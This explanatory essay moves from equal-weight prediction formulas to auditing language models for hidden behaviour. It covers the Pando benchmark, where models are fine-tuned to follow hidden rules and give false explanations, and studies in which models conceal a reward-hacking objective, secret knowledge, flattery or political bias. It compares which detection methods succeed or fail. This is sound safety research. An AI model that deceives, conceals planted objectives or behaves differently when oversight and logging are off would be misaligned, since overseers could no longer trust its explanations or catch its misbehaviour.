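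Each additional weight that a researcher fits to *n* cases lowers the proportion of variance explained in new cases by about (1 − *R*²)/*n* on average, where *R* is the correlation the optimal weights would achieve. In this example the optimal weights explain 26.2% of the variance and equal weights explain 22.9%. Regression estimates one more weight than a formula that fixes the ratio of the weights in advance, so on average it starts to do better than equal weights at about .738/.033, or 22 cases.

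Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) explains that equal weights are biased, because they are generally not the true ones, but they don't vary from sample to sample. Fitted weights are right on average but may be far off in any one sample. A compromise between the two can predict better. Darlington showed in 1978 that even with a single cue, the fitted weight predicts best after being multiplied by 1 / (1 + ((1 − *r*²)/*r*²)/(*n* − 3)), where *r* is the cue's true correlation with the outcome and *n* is the number of cases. For *r* = .3, the factor is .63 with 20 cases and .95 with 200. Modern methods usually pull weights towards zero in this way. De Rooij and colleagues instead pulled them towards each other, which improved predictions of depressive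 symptoms from a questionnaire about coping with emotions.

### Conditions that favour equal weights

Most of the conditions concern the cues. Someone has to know which cues are relevant and in which direction each one points. Each cue should also have a roughly monotone relation to the outcome, so that a higher value makes the outcome more likely whatever the other cues are. For example, psychiatric patients with higher scores on the schizophrenia scale are more likely to be psychotic, whatever their other scores. The relation need not be linear or even additive. The experimenters calculated the value of an ellipse by multiplying its three dimensions in pairs and adding the products, and the sum of the dimensions still correlated .97 with that value.

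Measurement error also helps linear formulas do well. Suppose an outcome occurs only when two cues both exceed a threshold. On a graph of the two cues, the region where it occurs has a square corner. If the researcher can measure the cues only with error, the best boundary for predicting the outcome becomes a curve, and with enough error it is close to a straight line. Dawes concluded that linear models do well partly because researchers tend to try them where relations are monotone and measurements are poor.

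Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, add a reason that applies even with unlimited data. A flexible model may learn curves and interactions that exist in one hospital or one year but not in the next. They prove, for a simple case, that a linear model predicts better in the new setting if less than half of the learned nonlinear part carries over. They also note that a complex pattern is worth learning if it stays the same everywhere, and that using a linear model does not protect against changes in a linear relation.

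Researchers disagree about how much data regression needs to outperform equal weights. Dawes (1979) put the threshold at 15 to 20 cases per cue. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, raised it to 100 cases per cue unless error is very small, and concluded that social scientists should almost never use regression weights for prediction. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly replicated their simulations with values more typical of social science, but concluded that researchers should keep ordinary regression unless they already know a great deal about how the variables are related. In simulations by Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, equal weights did best only when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and there were fewer than about 50 cases.

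No single ratio of cases to cues can settle whether fitting weights is worthwhile, because the break-even point also depends on how unequal the true weights are. For example, there were at most 78 psychiatric patients per questionnaire score, so the rule of 100 would have favoured equal weights, yet regression reached .46 on new cases and equal weights only .34. The gap in explained variance was almost 10 percentage points, and by the calculation used above, about 80 patients in total would have been enough to justify fitting.

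*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a statistician's blog post, objects that equal weights are chosen without using the data. It sensibly recommends that researchers with very few cases use them to test a formula, and fit weights only when they have cases to spare. Newman thought equal weights were rarely the best choice but still recommended always calculating them as a baseline for anything more elaborate.

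### Where equal weights fail

Abundant data removes the main advantage of equal weights, as it did with the psychiatric patients. Equal weights can also fail in other ways, regardless of how much data there is.

Adding a cue can make predictions worse if nobody knows which way it points. In the two-cue example, giving the second cue the wrong sign lowers the correlation from .48 to .18. A weak cue can do harm even with the right sign, since the first cue alone correlates .50 with the outcome and the equally weighted pair only .48. Adding a second cue at equal weight helps here only if its validity is above about .34. Dawes ended the 1972 paper by asking when to stop adding cues, and for two cues we can calculate the answer from the formula.

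Some outcomes depend on a combination of cues that no weighted sum can represent. For example, a system might misbehave when exactly one of two switches is on, where each switch is on half the time. Neither switch alone correlates with the misbehaviour, so the numerator of the formula is zero for every choice of weights. Fitting the weights won't help, and the researcher needs a different kind of model.

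Rare decisive facts, like the professor's broken leg, cause a different problem. Suppose a fact is true in one case in a thousand and always prevents an outcome that otherwise happens about half the time. Its correlation with the outcome is only about .03. If a researcher adds it at equal weight to an unrelated cue with a validity of .50, the formula's correlation with the outcome falls from .50 to .38. If the researcher leaves it out, the formula treats the exceptional cases like any others. Regression could find a suitable weight, but only from a sample large enough to contain several such cases.

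Equal weights also do badly when the cues conflict. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that cues normally conflict when people choose between options, because once they have discarded every option that is worse than another in all respects, the remaining ones are good in one respect at the expense of another. One of Dawes's favourite examples has this problem. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and two researchers gave stopping power and the risk of injury equal weight because the city's policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh them. McClelland notes that the two goals had a correlation of −.98. Equal weighting may have been a fair political compromise, but if the right weights had been 60 to 40, the equally weighted scores would have correlated only .45 with the correct ones.

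### Choosing the variables

Dawes and Corrigan wrote that "the whole trick" was knowing which variables to consider and then being able to add. Dawes predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, remarks that such a rule already contains expertise, because its variables were chosen for their relevance.

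The same is true of predicting bankruptcy. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would fail within three years, and were right about 74% of the time. Fitted linear models reached about 78% in other studies of the task. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly predicted the outcome for 80% of Libby's firms.

Something similar holds for the model that has ten facts in its prompt and approves requests when oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70. Suppose that this is the whole rule, and that each condition is true in half the cases, independently of the others. An investigator who knows the three conditions can count how many hold and predict "yes" when all three do, which is right every time and requires no fitting. If the investigator also counts one condition for each of the other seven facts, the correlation between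 the count and the answer falls from .65 to .36. The hard part is finding which three facts matter. An investigator who can easily query the model for more cases also has less reason than Dawes did to settle for a crude formula, since the prompt states the facts exactly. A count may also be unable to represent a planted rule that has several branches.

### The closest counterpart in interpretability

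Some probes are almost as simple as Dawes's formulas. Their weights are the difference between two average activations, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the same vector that researchers add in steering. They score a new activation vector *x* by the weighted sum θᵀ*x*. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this method to separate true statements from false ones.

These weights are improper in Dawes's sense, but they aren't equal. If the researcher first standardises each coordinate of the activations, the difference between the averages is proportional to that coordinate's correlation with the label. Dana and Dawes tested weights of this kind alongside equal ones. In the two-cue example, the weights are .5 and .3 and give a correlation of .50, compared with .48 for equal weights and .51 for optimal ones. They don't account for how the coordinates correlate with each other. Marks and Tegmark also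 describe a version that corrects for this by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which turns the probe into linear discriminant analysis, one of Dawes's proper models.

The probe differs from Dawes's formulas in its choice of variables. Dawes started with a few cues, and people already knew what each one meant and whether it should raise or lower the prediction. An activation vector has thousands of coordinates that mostly mean nothing individually, and the probe learns both the size and the sign of every weight from labelled examples. It can therefore pick up accidental patterns in the examples, which equal weights can't do. If most of the true statements happened to be about Europe, the probe's direction would partly represent Europe.

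Researchers instead use their expertise to choose the texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs of texts in which the model gives the same unfinished fact, for instance about Pluto, after being told that it is an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. Subtracting one version's average from the other's cancels whatever the two share, but not other effects of the changed instruction, such as traces of the word "deceptive" itself.

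Marks and Tegmark also prefer the simple direction because logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, can miss the direction along which a model represents truth, however many examples it is fitted to. Suppose the model represents another feature along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature because this separates the classes better. The tilt matters little for classification, and the two kinds of probe nearly tied on average in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). But a researcher who steers the model by adding the tilted direction to its activations also changes the other feature.

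## When do a model's internals add to what its answers already reveal?

If an investigator with an SAE discovers a model's hidden rule, this is evidence that the SAE helped only if the investigator could not have found the rule by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder: researchers credit a white-box tool with knowledge that prompting alone would have obtained. The mistake is easy to make with many test models, because the right question is enough to reveal their planted behaviour.

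Letting one method query the model more than another can also distort a comparison. In a recap of their project, Zhong and colleagues point to AuditBench, where the black-box auditor could question the model at length while the auditor with an SAE received its output on a fixed set of 50 prompts. Their own benchmark, Pando, is meant to measure how much a tool adds to what a model's answers already reveal. It gives every method the same few answers from models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all.

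### An upper limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues first prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let *D* be the questions and answers an investigator has seen, *V* an explanation obtained from the model, *W* the output of a white-box tool, *X* a new input, and *Y* the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Acc\*(*D*, *V*) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows *D*, *V* and *X*, and Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) is the accuracy of the best one that also knows *W*. Then

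0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The last term, *I*, is conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If a tool supplies 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, so the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If it supplies nothing new, the gain is zero, even if it would reveal a lot to someone who had not seen the explanation.

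The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore *W*. The proof of the upper limit compares η, the probability of a "yes" given *D*, *V* and *X*, with η′, the probability when *W* is also given.

1. The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(η, 1 − η), which equals ½ + |η − ½|. With *W*, it is right with probability ½ + |η′ − ½|.
2. The gain is therefore the average of |η′ − ½| − |η − ½|. By the triangle inequality, this is no larger than the average of |η′ − η|, the distance by which *W* moves the probability.
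3. For a yes-or-no outcome, |η′ − η| is the total variation distance between the two probability distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event.
4. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(½ KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution departs from another.
5. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The gain is therefore at most the square root of half the average divergence, and that average is, by definition, *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*).

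The limit is almost exact in some cases and very loose in others. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the tool's output always moves the probability of "yes" to 60% or 40%, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The tool supplies 0.0201 nats, which limits the gain to 10.03 points. If "yes" already has a 90% chance and the output moves it to either 80% or 100%, the tool supplies 0.075 nats and the limit is 19 points. But "yes" remains the best guess either way, so accuracy does not change.

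Zhong and colleagues don't estimate *I* for any real tool. We can tell from the proposition what a fair experiment has to hold constant, but not how the experiment will turn out.

### How the benchmark works

The test models are 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each one decides whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. A case has ten fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. The hidden rule is a decision tree that tests one to four fields. A tree of depth *d* tests *d* fields on the way to each of its 2^*d* endpoints, or leaves, which each give a yes or a no. The tests split the cases roughly in half, and between 40% and 60% of cases end in "yes".

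Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models only to answer, and another third to give the true reason after the answer. For each of the rest, they generated a second tree that shared no fields with the first, and trained the model to answer using the first tree but give reasons from the second. They trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings, and kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of test cases.

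In every investigation, GPT-5.1 receives ten randomly chosen cases with the test model's answers, plus the output of at most one other method on those ten cases, and writes a rule for predicting the answers. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other cases. Held-out accuracy is the share of these 90 cases on which GPT-4.1's prediction matches the test model's answer. Because the two language models and their instructions stay the same, the methods differ only in the extra information they provide.

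Zhong and colleagues also check whether the written rule names the right fields. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named fields that belong to the true rule) with recall (the share of the true rule's fields that the investigator named).

For prefill, Zhong and colleagues wrote the model's own answer followed by "because" and recorded the next ten tokens. For gradient attribution, they scored each field by adding up the sizes of the gradients for its tokens. Relevance patching (RelP) also scores each field but modifies the backward pass that computes the gradients. The remaining white-box tools were the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing. They tried several versions of some of these tools and reported the best.

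### Accuracy with true, false and missing explanations

The table gives held-out accuracy for each kind of training, followed by the F1 score for naming fields, all in per cent. Each figure is an average over 240 models. The 90% margin of error is about two points for the accuracies and three or four points for the F1 scores.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
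|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 / 61.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 |
| Prefill | 76.4 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.7 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 / 73.6 | 75.8 / 71.4 | 77.6 / 73.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 / 62.1 | 72.8 / 60.4 | 75.5 / 65.1 |
| SAE | 74.9 / 63.2 | 72.0 / 58.2 | 74.9 / 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 / 60.2 | 70.7 / 57.0 | 75.5 / 65.6 |

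Prefill did best when the models gave true reasons, at 81.8%, compared with 79.4% for RelP and 73.0% for the ten examples alone. When the models gave false reasons, prefill fell to 73.1%, slightly below the 75.0% for examples alone, while RelP reached 78.7%. The false reasons did less harm than they might have, probably because GPT-5.1 could check them against ten answers that still followed the true rule. Even so, investigators using prefill named fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

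RelP beat the examples alone by between 3.7 and 6.4 points, and ordinary gradient attribution beat them by just under 3 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, with results ranging from 2.3 points below the examples alone to 0.5 above.

The white-box advantage was larger when the investigator had seen fewer answers. With three examples, RelP led by about 10 points on the models that gave false reasons or none. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50, though the ranking of the methods changed little.

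Gradients helped more with naming the fields than with predicting the answers, especially for complicated rules. For rules with four fields, investigators using RelP found 46% of the true fields, and 81% of the fields they named were correct. With examples alone, they found 28%, and half of the fields they named were correct. But RelP raised their accuracy in predicting answers for these rules by less than four points, to 60.8%.

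The small number of examples explains part of this. A tree of depth four has 16 leaves. If all are equally likely, ten random cases miss more than eight of them on average. An investigator who knew every test in the tree, but had to learn from the ten cases which leaves lead to a yes, would have to guess on 52% of new cases. They would be right about 74% of the time overall. With three fields, they would be right 87% of the time. A true explanation of the ten cases doesn't remove this limit, because it describes only the leaves that those cases reached.

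### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools measure. For 80 of the car-buying models, they recorded the score each tool gave each of the five two-valued fields. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was scored, how much more on the field's value, and how much more on whether the hidden rule used the field.

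| Source of the scores | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, features ranked by how distinctive they are | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Logit-lens scores depend mostly on a field's name, whatever rule the researchers planted, while RelP scores depend mostly on whether the field affects the decision. RelP scores a field in the rule higher than one outside it about 90% of the time. The SAE scores do so about half the time, which is no better than chance.

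One of the models buys a car only if it is used. When it considered a used BMW, RelP gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.9, with price next at 6.8. One SAE version gave a feature labelled "describing condition" a score of 41, but a feature for references to BMW scored 101. The BMW feature is unrelated to the rule, but an investigator can't tell this from the list.

The explanation doesn't fit every tool that failed. The SAE version in the results table ranks features by gradient, and its scores also barely depended on the field. Its feature labels almost never mentioned anything about cars. The SAE scores count the features whose labels mention a field, so bad labels would produce the same result as uninformative features. Zhong and colleagues left circuit tracing out of this analysis, so its failure remains unexplained.

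The SAEs and transcoders had also been built for Gemma before the fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues say in their recap that they did not retrain these tools because of the cost, and because training an SAE on relevant cases might have leaked extra answers to the investigator. The fine-tuning changed only the attention blocks, while transcoders imitate the feed-forward blocks, so circuit tracing may have been poorly suited to finding the planted change.

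Zhong and colleagues trust their negative results more than their positive ones. Each field in the prompt corresponds to a few specific words, which suits a method that adds up scores word by word. A real model's reasons may not separate so neatly, which is a good reason to doubt that the gains from gradients would carry over to a real audit. The negative results are convincing for ready-made tools, but they don't show that SAEs trained on these particular models would fail.

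### Comparing substitutes

The proposition limits how much a tool's output can help a predictor who already has the examples and the explanation. In the experiment, only the prefill investigator saw an explanation, while the RelP investigator saw the examples and the scores. The results, 81.8% for prefill and 79.4% for RelP, therefore show that a true explanation can replace RelP, but they don't measure how much RelP would help an investigator who already had the explanation.

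The scores might add nothing to the explanations, since both identify the relevant fields. But they could help because the explanations were incomplete. Ten tokens are too few to state three conditions such as low oversight, disabled logging and risk above 70, so GPT-5.1 probably received many explanations that were cut off.

Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing the combination when they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the investigator. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, starting from one that received both prefill and gradients. The final version used prefill, RelP, a list of simple rules that fitted the ten cases, and rewritten instructions. On car-buying models that had learned no explanations, it reached 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. On models that gave false explanations, it reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7%. The gains can't be credited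 to the explanations because too many other things changed at once, and Zhong and colleagues report no result for this version on the models that gave true explanations.

The label "no explanation" is also only approximately right. Zhong and colleagues say in their recap that asking these models for a reason sometimes produced relevant information, even though their training had included no reasons. This may be why prefill did slightly better than the examples alone on such models.

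Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should always test white-box tools in combination with questioning, since anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly prompt it too. They did so with 163 models trained to give biased answers to medical questions. An investigator agent could question each model, and in some runs it could also use steering, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a method related to the logit lens. All three tools helped the agent identify a bias about race, but steering lowered its average score for a bias about age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias, the better questioning alone tended to work (correlation 0.79).

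Karvonen and colleagues also measured directly how much internals add, using behaviour that nobody had planted. Their predictors judged whether an edit to a prompt would change what a model did. All of them saw the original prompt and response, and some could also consult a tool that describes activations. Given one edit that changed the behaviour and one that didn't, the predictor with only the transcript ranked them correctly 81.4% of the time. Predictors with a tool did so between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time.

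The tools' output did contain information about which edits mattered. In a subset of the cases, another language model found clues supporting a connection for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Given one edit of each kind, the clues alone ranked the pair correctly 60% of the time, compared with 77% for the predictor that had read only the transcript. Adding the clues to that predictor's judgement improved it by only a tenth of a point, because the transcript already contained the same information.

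In their summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, don't include a comparison with a reader who sees only the transcript. Without that comparison, they write, it is generally impossible to tell how much of the evidence came from the tools.

### A stronger baseline without internals

The Pando investigators could have learned more from the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that uses no language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten answers, and predicts by a majority vote of the rest. It was right 77.1% of the time on models without explanations, 76.3% on those with true explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones.

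RelP led this program by only 0.2 points on the last group. On the other two, it led by 2.6 and 3.1 points, about half its lead over GPT-5.1 with the same examples. The program also beat ordinary gradient attribution on two of the three groups. Much of the internals' apparent contribution could therefore have come from better use of the answers.

The program has an unfair advantage, because its designers knew that the hidden rules were decision trees. GPT-5.1 had to work out the form of the rule as well as its content, and an auditor of a real model would have the same problem. The program was also worse than RelP at naming the fields, with an F1 score of 68.0% compared with 78.4% on models without explanations. So the gradients supplied information about the fields that neither GPT-5.1 nor the program extracted from the examples. Nobody has yet given the program RelP's scores and measured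 how much its predictions improve.

### Small models and fixed questions

A model with two billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might explain its behavior better or represent its rule differently. Results also depend on how the models were trained. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car-buying models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Changes in model quality accounted for a quarter of the variation in how much the lens's accuracy changed. This relationship did not hold for prefill or ordinary gradient attribution.

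Wang and colleagues also found that the investigator is unreliable. They ran it five times with RelP on a model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it usually reported a different rule. In one run it concluded that the model answered yes when an odd number of three conditions held, but two of those conditions used fields that weren't in the true rule. Averaging over hundreds of models hides this variation, but an auditor usually has only one model to investigate.

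The most important restriction was that the investigators could not choose their questions. In an ordinary black-box investigation, someone who suspected that logging mattered would turn it off and see whether the answer changed. Zhong and colleagues ruled this out. While searching for a better investigator, Claude Code proposed editing the field values, and they told it that new inputs were against the rules.

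This restriction favours gradients, because a gradient estimates how the answer would respond if a field changed, and an investigator who can edit the field can observe that response directly. Zhong and colleagues use such edits to establish which fields matter. They change one field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and count it as relevant if the answer changes in more than 1% of trials. By this definition, questioning would identify every relevant field given enough queries. RelP's advantage in this benchmark is that it gets some of the same information from ten queries.

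Saving queries this way is useful when they are scarce, for instance because a provider limits them or each one requires running a long task. It matters much less to someone who can send a small model thousands of prompts for a few dollars.

### Information that an investigator can use

A white-box tool is useful if its output lets someone predict a model's behaviour without running the model on every input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a new input and see what it does, but that is just another query and doesn't explain the behaviour.

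The proposition concerns a predictor with unlimited skill and computing power. Such a predictor would benefit from a description of the rule written in cipher, as long as the cipher could in principle be broken. A real investigator who couldn't break it would gain nothing. The circuit-tracing investigator had a similar problem, because it received graphs of up to about 200,000 tokens in which any useful information was hard to find.

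Investigators can fail to use information they are given. In one example from the final version of the automated search, the true rule used a car's colour, horsepower and drivetrain. RelP ranked drivetrain first, horsepower second and colour third, but GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used only drivetrain and colour. That rule explained most of the ten examples and was right on 75% of the new cases. GPT-5.1 had instructions to start with one or two fields and add more only if necessary.

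A tool can therefore fail for at least three reasons. Its output may contain no information about the behaviour, it may repeat what the answers already reveal, or the investigator may not know how to use it. An accuracy score can't distinguish these cases. The analysis of field scores helps because it tests the tool's output without involving GPT-5.1. It shows that RelP's scores contain more information than the investigators used. It also shows that the SAE labels were uninformative, but not whether the features themselves were.

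### Rare triggers

Pando's rules are unusually easy to observe because each answer occurs in about half of all cases. But a dangerous behaviour might appear in only one case in a thousand or one in a million. If a trigger is present in a share *p* of cases, *k* random queries will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that ten queries miss it | Queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
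|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1 in 16 | 52% | 47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | about 3 million |

Average accuracy barely reflects the failure when its trigger is rare. If the trigger occurs in one case in a thousand, a tool that identified it perfectly would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

The white-box tools in this benchmark would probably miss such a trigger too, because they analyse the same ten cases. Gradients are also weak when several conditions must hold at once. Suppose a model misbehaves only if oversight is low, logging is off and risk is high. In a case where none of these is true, changing any one field doesn't change the answer. If the model followed the rule exactly, the slope for each field would be zero. A real network only approximates its rule, so some slope may remain, but it may be misleading. One car-buying model's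 rule used only fuel economy. RelP ranked fuel economy first for the cars this model rejected, but ranked price, horsepower and year above it for one car the model approved.

An investigator who can choose the inputs can test for unsupervised misbehaviour by setting oversight to low and logging to off, and find in a few queries what random sampling would take much longer to find. This requires guessing the right kind of trigger, which is easy for a field called "logging" but almost impossible for an arbitrary password. A white-box tool might help with the guess. If RelP gave logging a high score on ordinary cases, the investigator could vary it in the next few queries. Zhong and colleagues could not observe this benefit because they fixed the cases in advance. As a next step, they propose letting investigators choose their own queries, especially for deeper trees, where random cases often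 miss the informative branches.

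## Which methods find hidden behaviour in audits of language models?

The investigators in Pando knew that each model followed a rule about ten fields, but they couldn't choose what to ask it. Auditors usually can ask a model anything but don't know what they are looking for. In three studies closer to that situation, researchers hid something in a language model, trained the model not to admit it, and compared methods of discovering it.

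### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model with an objective that the teams knew nothing about. The objective involved reward models. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they often first train a reward model to predict how people will rate an answer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes too highly if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

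Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench*. *The Model Organism Lottery* describes one successful method, which was to inspect the active SAE features. But Marks and colleagues had trained this SAE on the invented documents, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. That was an unusual advantage, because someone auditing an ordinary model has no documents that describe the problem. The game also can't show how much the SAE added to the teams' other techniques, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again without the SAE.

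Questioning also produced some evidence when Marks and colleagues tried two ways of getting the model to write as someone other than the assistant. With one method, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the errors, and with the other, 11.4% did. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 is revealing is 21% at the lower rate and 91% at the higher rate. A method that looks weak when researchers score single answers may therefore work well for an auditor who can collect dozens.

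Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to conceal the objective more effectively. Both questioning methods then revealed almost nothing. An off-the-shelf SAE, which had not been trained on the documents, did contain a suggestive feature that became active when the model exploited an error, for instance by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so its usual meaning gives little hint of a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the answer when they picked out the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

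Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got the rebuilt model to describe more of its habits. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known habits, so that adding it to a related model makes that model describe its own habits when asked. This is a white-box tool because it changes the model's weights, but its output is an answer to a question. Across 100 questions, the rebuilt model described 16 of the 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. Its answers never mentioned that it was trying to please a reward model, which is what the habits had in common.

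Automated investigators can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

### Secrets that a model uses but does not state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two families of methods more directly. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word such as "gold". Another follows an extra, encoded instruction in the prompt. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender, though nothing in the conversation indicates it.

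The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. From one transcript and the output of one method, it made one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction. The results below are for transcripts containing a direct question about the secret, which the audited model mostly refused to answer. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and those for the instruction are ratings from 0 to 100 of how close the best guess came.

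| Information added to the transcript | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The model's continuation of the user's side | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Words most similar to the SAE features | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |

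A black-box method did best for every secret, by a wide margin for the instruction and a small one for the word, which almost no method revealed. The white-box tools usually helped, but which one worked best depended on the secret. Descriptions of SAE features, for example, worked well for gender but hardly at all for the word. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which of these tools to trust.

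Cywiński and colleagues suggest why the white-box tools did worse. A model can refuse to answer a question without using its secret, so its activations during a refusal may not contain the secret. They also ran the white-box tools on ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint. The hints alone let the auditor guess the word 42.1% of the time. With the logit lens or either of the two lists of similar words, the auditor succeeded 84% to 85% of the time.

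For the secret word, reading activations while the model gave a hint worked far better than any black-box method used after a direct question. But Cywiński and colleagues didn't test black-box methods on the ordinary requests, where an auditor could have asked for more hints. They acknowledge that a longer conversation might reveal these secrets without any special technique.

The auditor also received the same kinds of readout from the original model, which had no secret. The share of correct guesses at the secret word then fell from 42.1% to between 8.9% and 29.9%, depending on the tool. Irrelevant output from a white-box tool can therefore make an auditor less accurate than it would be with no tool.

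### Fifty-six models with fourteen behaviours

AuditBench, the largest of these comparisons, uses copies of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in a particular context. One model praises everything that researchers from Anthropic show it but treats other people normally, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

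The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. For the transcript-trained models, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the document-trained models, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. This produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in all.

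The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. The researchers carried out 16 runs per model in each of 13 conditions, for a total of 896 runs per condition.

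Five conditions added white-box tools. Three gave the investigator SAE features, logit lens output, or descriptions from activation oracles, which are language models trained to put activations into words. The other two let it steer the model by adding either a direction meant to make the model more honest or one derived from prefills that had led models to admit their behaviour.

The black-box tools were prefill, sampling the user's side of the conversation, and text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In the basic versions, the investigator wrote each prompt. In the scaffolded versions, a separate language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator received all the prompts and responses. In a further condition, the investigator received summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing program.

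| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A basic black-box tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefill | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded sampling of the user's side | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

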